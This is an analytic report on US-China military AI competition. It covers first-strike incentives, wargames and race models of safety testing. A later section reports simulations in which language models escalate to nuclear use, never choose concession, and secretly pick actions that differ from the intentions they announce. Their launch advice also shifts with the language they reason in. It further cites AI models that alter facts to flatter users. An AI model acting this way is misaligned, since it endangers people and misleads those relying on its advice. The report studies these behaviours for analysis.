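China's aims for Taiwan would also create demand for military AI. A commander trying to land an army on the island would want software to coordinate ships, aircraft and missiles even if the United States had no such software. But American plans affect which equipment that commander needs. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to meet a Chinese invasion fleet with thousands of flying, floating and underwater drones. If China buys defenses against drones in response, it will still be doing so because it wants to be able to cross the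 Taiwan Strait.

Economic policy also drives China's military AI programs. The 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and covered the economy and society as well as defense. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages companies and universities to share their work with the armed forces. The search company Baidu, for instance, set up a joint laboratory for command technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group. Such arrangements give the military suppliers with products to offer, regardless of what the Pentagon does.

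*Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that when Xi asked the armed forces in July 2026 to make more use of uncrewed and intelligent technologies, he spoke of protecting China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". In this account, he did not mention American AI. Leaders of most countries describe their arms programs in similarly broad terms, so the omission is weak evidence about whether China's programs are a response to American ones.

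### Lim's argument about the generals

Lim argues that Xi wants AI to make up for commanders he does not trust, a motive that has little to do with foreign rivals. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership positions have a permanent holder and that acting officers occupy nearly half. Xi could fill the vacancies on the Central Military Commission at a single party meeting, but he has not. Lim infers that Xi considers the damage acceptable for the sake of political reliability, or that he now runs the military through his personal staff and no longer needs a working commission.

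Lim builds on a March 2026 study in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They suggested that China's leaders might turn to decision-support software because they regard their officers as "weak and inexperienced". There is almost no support for this idea in the military's newspaper, which insists on human command.

He also thinks the plan will probably defeat itself. Software that advises commanders needs accurate reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, but officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong incentive to report good news. If a brigade claims that 90 percent of its vehicles work when only 60 percent do, the software will recommend attacks that the brigade cannot carry out. Targeting systems that learn from radar or satellite images would suffer much less because they don't depend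 on officers' reports.

*PLA Daily* writers often discuss bad data. The number of articles connecting AI with data quality rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. In June 2026, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Lim found no article that considered what happens when frightened officers alter facts in the same way. He allows that the writers may see the problem but be unable to write about it.

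There is less evidence for Xi's motive than for the vacancies. A China Leadership Monitor analysis of the purged officers' careers finds more support for a different view, that most purges aim to clean up corrupt parts of the military so that it will be ready for combat by 2027. On that view, Xi wants better machines as well as better officers, not as a substitute for them.

Lim's explanation also has a timing problem, because Xi made military AI a priority in 2017, more than eight years before he removed the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* describes the purges as a years-long campaign, so distrust could have played some part from the start. But distrust explains an interest in command software much better than an interest in drone swarms or undersea sensors. To the extent that Lim is right, American restraint would do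 little to slow China's work on AI for command.

### How far China's plans exceed its abilities

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what Chinese specialists thought was holding their military back. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. Military researchers wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote 16.

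Most of the 59 articles' authors thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University, a leading technical school, described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered an overstatement. The specific complaints are more informative:

- **Data.** China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it lacks combat records for training its systems. Exercises are less intense than battle, and software trained on them may behave differently in a real one. Experts at a naval academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper.
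- **Sensors.** Chinese companies make many kinds, but their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Underwater sensors are a particular weakness.
- **Communications.** Drones produce more video than military networks can carry, and jamming can cut their links. Uncrewed submarines can barely communicate over long distances at all.
- **Standards and testing.** Developers lack common rules for data, software and trials, so systems from different suppliers may not work together. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

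Hegseth counts American combat data as an advantage for the same reason. Limited access to chips also constrains China. Sizov (2026) reports, in a Ukrainian-language news report, that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced processors from the American company Nvidia.

Bresnick warns that many of the writers would not have known about secret programs, and that those who did could not have written about them. Censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism. The newest articles are almost four years old. The procurement study he published with Probasco and McFaul in 2026 found the Chinese military further along than most observers assumed, with prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and tracking submarines. Some of the obstacles may have shrunk since 2022, though a country cannot buy combat data.

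A gap between plans and abilities makes it harder to judge when a reaction began. If Chinese leaders decided in 2015 to answer the Third Offset, the weapons might not appear until the 2020s, when they would look like a response to something else. The gap could also lead American planners to mistake a Chinese article about a future swarm for a description of an existing one.

Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races. They still wanted China to develop these technologies, because they saw no better way to win a future war. Shared awareness of the danger is therefore not enough to stop the competition, just as both states in the Prisoner's Dilemma arm even though they understand the result.

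### How far the United States is reacting to China

Work began the Third Offset in response to Chinese and Russian missiles, and China had built many of its missiles in response to what American forces did to Iraq in 1991. A history that starts in 2014 leaves this out and shows only an American program and a Chinese response. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own ‘Offset’ Strategy?* (2019) observed that Work and Greg Grant were by then describing the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's own offset strategy.

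The United States has also reacted to perceived Chinese progress in AI. Kania writes that American worries about China's progress increased the demand for a national AI strategy, and the first Trump administration launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* attributes the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports partly to a belief in Washington that China was winning.

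| Date | Step | Likely causes in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| After 1991 | China modernizes its forces for high-technology war | The American victory over Iraq |
| 2014 | The United States announces the Third Offset | Chinese missiles and air defenses |
| 2017 | China adopts a national AI plan and makes military AI a priority | The Third Offset and the White House reports on AI |
| 2019 | The United States launches the American AI Initiative | China's progress in AI |
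| 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips | Fear that China would overtake it |
| April 2026 | *PLA Daily* writers call for faster use of AI | American use of AI against Iran |

The table oversimplifies the exchange, because every step also had other causes. AlphaGo contributed to the Chinese decisions of 2017. The Third Offset was a response to Russia as well as China, and Pentagon officials mainly cited the war in Ukraine to justify their recent requests for drone money.

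China's influence on the January 2026 AI memorandum is harder to trace, since Hegseth named no country in it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets it as part of a contest with China over which military can spread AI through its forces faster. That reading is reasonable, because the memorandum refers to an arms race and no other adversary has an AI industry comparable to America's. But American companies were releasing better models every few months, and the Pentagon would have wanted them even without competition from China. The Chinese military has much the same reason to want what its own technology companies produce.

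Specialists in each country also tend to think their own country is behind. Many American officials and commentators have warned that China is winning or soon will be, while most of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead. They cannot both be right about the whole field, but each could be right about part of it if, for example, the United States leads in software and China in drone production. Believing they are behind is enough to keep both countries competing, even if neither wants dominance.

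## Does a lead in military AI give anyone a reason to strike first

A country can be far stronger than its rival without either gaining anything by attacking first. The pressure to attack first comes from how much worse a country would fare if it were struck first than if it struck first. Some uses of military AI would hardly change that difference. Others, such as software that finds hidden nuclear launchers, could increase it even if the software's owner never planned an attack.

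### The first-strike calculation

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Fear of this kind makes an attack rational when the rival is likely enough to strike. Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace, *F* if it strikes first, and *S* if it is struck first. If the rival attacks with probability *q*, the country loses *qS* on average by waiting. It loses less by striking first when *qS* is larger than *F*, or equivalently when *q* is larger than *F*/*S*.

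| | Cost of striking first (*F*) | Cost of being struck first (*S*) | Striking pays if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| The rival learns to find the country's missiles | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| The rival becomes stronger in every kind of fighting | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| The country hides its missiles well | 80 | 85 | 94% |

In the second row, better targeting lets the rival destroy much more in a surprise attack, so a 50 percent chance of attack is enough to give the country a reason to strike first. In the third row, the rival's overall advantage is even larger, because the country loses heavily whatever it does. But the country gains little by striking first, so the threshold returns to 80 percent.

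The formula is a simple case of one by Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk" and used it to criticize a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed the missiles, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, which would have given Soviet leaders more to lose by waiting and more reason to think that the Americans might attack. Ellsberg preferred weapons that could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike, such as missiles on submarines.

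Software that tracks missiles has the same two effects. The country whose missiles it finds would lose more if struck first, and the software's owner would lose less by striking first. If the owner's *F* falls from 80 to 30 while its *S* stays at 100, its threshold drops to 30 percent. The other country can work this out and should raise its estimate of *q*.

A country may also lose something by staying at peace, as in the earlier example about Taiwan. If China's leaders thought they would lose 50 by waiting even without an American attack, the threshold would be (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60 percent. If *S* were 200, it would be 20 percent. The same targeting software is therefore more dangerous in a crisis over something that one side cannot bear to lose.

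Schelling's own result was more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) set the value of peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, being surprised at −*h*, and a simultaneous attack at 0. He gave each side a known probability *P* of attacking through madness or accident. Two calm sides stay at peace if *P* is below 1 − *h*, and both attack if it is above. If *h* is 0.5, each can tolerate almost an even chance that the other will attack irrationally. Below the limit, fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely, because both can see that neither has a reason to strike first.

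Fear builds on itself when a worried side becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling's example was a warning system that has to tell bombers from seagulls. A frightened government sets the system to react to weaker evidence, so it misses fewer bombers but mistakes more seagulls for bombers. Its rival sees a greater risk of a mistaken attack and sets its own system to react to weaker evidence too.

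Schelling also found that a country can gain by limiting its own ability to surprise its rival. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the limit on *P* becomes 1 − *Qh*. When *h* is 0.8, the risk of an irrational attack must stay below 20 percent for peace to survive if surprise attacks always succeed, but only below 60 percent if they succeed half the time. He thought a country should be willing to visibly weaken its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even to pay for a better warning system for its enemy. A military that hopes to win by acting before its opponent can react would find this advice hard to follow.

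### Finding hidden missiles

Mobile launchers and submarines survive because an attacker does not know where they are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI might find them. Drones could watch for launchers continuously while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean set out to collect ocean data and train software to track targets better than people can.

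Fast processing matters because the launchers move. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometers half an hour after a satellite photographs it. If software cuts the delay to five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 55 square kilometers.

But a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. If the chance for each launcher is 95 percent, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 percent. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently. A single cyberattack on the defender's command system could disable many launchers, and a single flaw in the attacker's software could cause many strikes to fail.

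In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that even artificial general intelligence would make such a strike reliable. The defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real enemy, so it would risk its own cities on untested software. Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. He expects it to act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective and so preserves nuclear deterrence (cited in Lonergan, 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

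These doubts are convincing about what an attacker could count on, but a defender may still believe its forces are vulnerable, because a government can't see how well its rival's tracking works. The Soviets couldn't when the United States secretly followed their submarines. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes experts convened by RAND who worried that AI could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

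A country with such fears can also use AI to protect its ability to retaliate. RAND gives the example of Russia's underwater drone Poseidon. After an American first strike on the Kremlin, the drone would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour, avoid antisubmarine defenses on its own and attack the American coast. If Poseidon makes Russian leaders more confident that they could retaliate, they have less reason to strike first.

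### China's nuclear expansion

China offers the best evidence of how a nuclear power reacts when it thinks its deterrent is in danger. It kept a small arsenal for decades, but the Pentagon estimates that its stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to a little over 600 in 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China has also built more than 300 new missile silos.

In a 2023 study based on Chinese-language writings, Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan concluded that this change was largely a response to American advances in conventional weapons and missile defense. Chinese strategists feared that accurate non-nuclear missiles could destroy much of a small arsenal on the ground and that interceptors could stop the rest. Hiim and his coauthors called this an "entangled" security dilemma because competition in conventional weapons had spread to nuclear ones.

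Simple arithmetic shows why a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. If a first strike destroys 90 percent of its arsenal and the attacker's defenses can stop 20 warheads, a country that starts with 200 warheads has 20 left, and none get through. If it starts with 600, it has 60 left and 40 get through. Tripling the arsenal therefore restores the ability to retaliate, but it also adds to the arms race.

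The study supports critics of American superiority on one important point, since it suggests that a conventional lead can cause a nuclear buildup. It is weaker evidence about AI, because when analysts found the new silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, the American programs that worried Chinese strategists were mostly missiles, sensors and interceptors. AI that made those weapons more effective would presumably add to the same fear, but nobody has shown how many warheads, if any, China has built because of AI. Chinese leaders have not explained the expansion in detail, and they may also want a larger arsenal for prestige or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan.

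More warheads should make China less afraid of waiting in a crisis. But the Pentagon reports that China is also preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack instead of after absorbing one, which may have the opposite effect. Missiles that leave their silos in time are safe from a first strike, but China would then depend on its warning system to distinguish a real attack from a false alarm.

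### Networks worth attacking early

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has identified a reason to strike first that does not involve nuclear weapons, which she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. In a 2016 CNAS essay, she argued that digital networks gave the American military much of its power, but that once a military can no longer fight without its networks, an enemy has a reason to attack them at the start of a war. The United States might then suffer a crippling first blow, or strike first itself to protect its networks.

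For example, an American force might have a fighting strength of 100 with its network and 40 without it, against a rival with a strength of 70. The United States is ahead, but the outcome of a war may depend on who strikes first, because losing the network would leave the American force much weaker than its rival. American commanders therefore have a reason to destroy the rival's jammers and hacking units before the rival can use them. A force with a strength of 85 with its network and 75 without it would have a smaller lead, but it could wait because it would still be stronger than the rival if it lost the network.

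Schneider later compared the digital revolution with other military revolutions and concluded that such revolutions are destabilizing only when a military depends heavily on the new capability and its enemies can exploit the weaknesses that come with it. She thought that more centralized systems and a greater need for data could make the digital revolution more destabilizing.

Military AI could increase this dependence. If an AI system plans strikes for an entire region, the data center that runs it becomes worth attacking on the first day of a war. Some Chinese military scholars already describe data centers this way. Keeping copies of the software on ships and aircraft would reduce the risk, as would practicing how to fight without it. It is harder to judge whether a rival could exploit the weakness. A hacker needs to gain access before the war and cannot be sure of still having it when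 the order to attack comes. This uncertainty should make a first strike less attractive, but it may also encourage a hacker to use the access before the defender closes it.

### Less time to decide

Fast weapons give leaders less time to find out whether an attack is real. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Modern AI played no part in that error, but Horowitz uses the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to show the risks of having fewer watch officers or of officers trusting the software too much. Developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks.

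Horowitz is also concerned about conventional wars. If AI lets one side fight much faster, the other may fear losing its leaders or its command system before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That side might then adopt launch on warning or authorize lower-ranking officers in advance to fire, though a government that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to do either. Hurried leaders are also more likely to rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

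AI can give leaders more or less time to decide, depending on which side's AI improves. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need 8 minutes to confirm the warning, and the order to retaliate takes 7 minutes to reach the forces. The president then has 10 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the warning in 2 minutes would raise this to 16. But if AI also lets the rival disable the command system in 12 minutes instead of 25, the president would have only 3 minutes, even with the better software.

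One RAND study of emerging technologies found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several work together. A country might tolerate a rival's better submarine tracking, but it would be much more frightened if that rival could also disrupt its command system and intercept the missiles that survived a first strike.

### Preventing a rival's dominance

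The calculation so far concerns preemption. The case for a preventive attack, which responds to a long-term shift in power, depends on how likely the rival is to become dominant and how bad that would be for the attacker.

Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance through AI, and that this dominance would do the government 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 20 units, so starting a war that would do the government 80 units of harm makes no sense. An act of sabotage that would do it 5 units of harm is worth trying if the chance of success is above 25 percent. Deniable methods that do the attacker little harm therefore make preventive action attractive much earlier than war would.

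In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed turning this motive into a system of deterrence. They argued that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to disarm its rivals. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage any open bid for dominance, first by spying and secretly tampering with the training of AI models, then by cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centers. If every government expected this, none would try. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

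The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually easy to recognize, whereas under this proposal a government threatens to attack because of what its rival is building. The government has to decide when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance, and the rival has to guess what it will decide.

In her reply, Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, says she thinks it is very hard to deter a country from developing superintelligence. A government cannot make a clear threat against a capability that nobody can describe, and it has no reliable signs that a rival is about to succeed. If everyone believes the prize is enormous, no threat may be large enough. She also points out that a country can develop a powerful system long before its military learns to use it, so there may be no single moment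 when the balance changes.

Lonergan concedes that a believable threat to data centers, power supplies or access to advanced chips could influence a rival's choices. But she expects governments to have more success deterring particular uses of military AI in particular situations, as they have with some cyberattacks. Successful deterrence also requires reassuring a country that it will not suffer the threatened harm if it complies. She warns that autonomous systems could weaken this reassurance if their owner can't stop them in time, or if the other side suspects it can't.

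Other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about how to reduce the motive for preventive attack. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead is the most dangerous, so fast and open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to cause accidents and conflict, and warns that a state might feel it has to strike if it believes a rival will soon neutralize its deterrent. Karl Mueller recommends some combination of protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering rewards such as shared technology. He notes that retaliation is a weak threat against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

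The proposal and most of the replies are about future AI, not the drones and planning software that the United States is buying now. They still matter for American policy, because a Chinese planner who takes Hegseth's goal of AI dominance literally could see it as the kind of bid that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage. Kreps's argument also implies that having a public goal while keeping progress secret is especially bad.

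### Wargames with human players

No country has used modern AI in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use games to study what might happen. RAND published the best-known game with autonomous forces in 2020. *The Serious Side of Gaming*, by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a future in which China is the dominant power in its region and confronts the United States, Japan and South Korea. All sides have AI and autonomous weapons.

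Players in RAND's wargame showed resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines, much as a government might put its forces on alert. RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with machines might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

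This was an exploratory game, and Wong and her colleagues did not repeat it with slower weapons to see whether the escalation disappeared. It shows that people can lose control of a crisis through the way they set up their machines. China was the stronger power in the scenario, so the game does not test American overmatch.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) used a more controlled design. The researchers recruited 107 national security experts to play advisers to the American president in an imaginary crisis in 2026, when an American carrier group encountered many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told each team about the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (a lot or a little), so they could compare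 teams that differed only in this information.

The researchers then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' recommendations could be more aggressive than the experts', and they varied considerably with the details of the scenario. These results are a reason to be cautious about replacing human players with models, even though models are much cheaper.

### Crises played by language models

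In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the most detailed simulation of a nuclear crisis with language models, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

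In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a full nuclear attack. Nuclear threats and strikes made opponents back down only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Payne counted three cases. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in another, but the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario built around fear of a first strike.

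In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents but lost all four games it played against other models, because they came to predict that it would hold back. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Payne concludes that superiority is useless without a visible willingness to use it. If that were true of governments, a country seeking overmatch might have to behave more aggressively to benefit from its lead. But four games is a very small sample, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

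Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game between a rising power and a declining one, with the models writing about acting before their chance disappeared. However, the rising power's instructions said that "this opportunity may not come again", so the scenario supplied the motive. The result shows that the models could follow the logic of preventive war, but not that they would reason this way without that cue.

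The 95 percent figure looks less extraordinary given how many decisions each game contained. A game lasted about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of involving nuclear use, about 95 percent of games would include it at least once. This is only a rough guide, because choices in a game depend on earlier ones.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured single decisions instead. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats.

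The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might be sound strategy for a weak country with few alternatives, or it might reflect how people write about North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

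The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a first strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the nuclear power was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent.

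The effect was not universal, as five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language. The task also made launching the winning move, did not mention civilians and presented the scenario as a board game, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. But no one would expect a real government to become more than twice as likely to launch because its advisers thought in English.

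### What simulations can show about governments

A game can reveal a chain of events that planners had overlooked, as the RAND game did when players gave their weapons more freedom and then lost control of the pace. It can't show how often governments would make the same choices. Human players know that nobody will die. Developers train language models on a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction, and their training methods may make the models more or less cautious. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

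Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that wargames designed to simulate combat are useful for finding military problems but are poor guides to deterrence and escalation. Designing one game to study both combat and the decision to go to war is very hard, because the first requires details about missiles and fuel and the second requires details about politics.

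Governments sometimes learn from wargames even when the games don't prove how a real war would go. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear war. The result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had started.

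The simulations with language models are more useful as evidence about the models themselves. If a military uses a model to draft options in a crisis, it matters a great deal that the model never suggests a concession, or that its advice changes when someone asks again. The danger depends on how officers treat the advice. Samotin (2026), a researcher at the United States Military Academy, notes that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is still limited, although American forces have already used AI decision aids in the war against Iran.

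## Does racing for superiority weaken testing

Test and evaluation establishes whether a weapon works and how it fails, but it takes time that a government in a race may not want to spend. Formal models of such races predict that a large lead can make a country more careful, but only under certain conditions. The American record since 2025 fits that prediction poorly, because the Pentagon says it is ahead in military AI but has cut back on oversight of testing.

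### Why a lead can pay for caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They thought the model also suited other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

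A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level slightly below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, because its system works with that probability. Conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's system works with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The two choices are equally good when

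*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

At any higher level of safety, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
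| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

A leader with a narrow lead risks being overtaken if it is cautious. If the leader in the first row chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a level just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for conceding. The leader in the second row can be much more careful without losing. This supports the case for overmatch, since a country that is far enough ahead has time to finish its trials.

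But the last row shows that halving enmity makes the leader as careful as doubling its lead would. If a drive for superiority increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. A government that announces a goal of dominance could easily increase its rival's enmity.

For a lead to protect testing, the rival also has to know about it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 38 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows either capability, 63 percent when each knows only its own, and 59 percent when both know both. Full information helps when it reveals a wide gap, but it often reveals a narrow one,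 and then both teams cut their precautions.

The model fits military AI only loosely. It assumes a single finish line and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, whereas a drone that crashes mostly hurts its owner. It fits better where a failure, such as a false warning of attack, could start a war that neither side wants.

### When the country behind gambles

In that model, a follower that is far enough behind gives up. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe explain in *Safety Not Guaranteed* why a real follower might keep competing. In their model, two governments repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The government that is behind can still win if it deploys early and is lucky.

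The trailing rival waits if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is too weak to have much chance. The risk of disaster then rises if it catches up. If the two are very hostile and the trailing rival is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up because it no longer has to gamble.

A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a disaster does each side 1 unit of harm, losing the race does *e* units, and the government that is behind is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and an 80 percent chance of losing the race later. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.8*e*, which is less than *e* whenever *e* is above 0.5. If the chance of winning is only 2 percent, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.88*e*, and deploying is worthwhile only when *e* is above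 0.83.

China could well be a capable and hostile rival in this sense. In that case, an American lead might give American testers more time and Chinese testers less. The leader may also hurry, because finishing first prevents the rival from causing a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues add that making a technology somewhat safer can backfire. A government might refuse to field a weapon with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster but accept one with a 10 percent chance. The improvement would then raise the risk from zero to 10 percent.

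### Testing as a "blocker"

In its January 2026 memorandum on AI, the Department of War listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models leaves little time for trials, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules not set by statute.

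If the United States has the lead that Hegseth described, the model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the country should give up some of that lead to take precautions. Hegseth may privately think the lead is narrow, or he may think the country would begin to lose it by slowing down at all.

Thirty days is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. At 50 realistic trials a day, that takes 60 days. If the supplier then releases a new model, the old result may no longer hold, so the testers have to repeat at least part of the work.

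Hegseth also ordered statistics on how quickly officials deploy AI, how much people use it and how much it helps their missions, and he wanted future funding to depend mainly on use and mission impact. Frequent failures would presumably hurt a system's results on these measures, but a rare, disastrous failure wouldn't affect them until it happened.

He did not abolish testing, but much of it would happen after fielding instead of before. He wanted "continuous field experimentation", in which units use a system and report problems within days. His board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. The waiver matters more for software and smaller programs that those laws may not cover.

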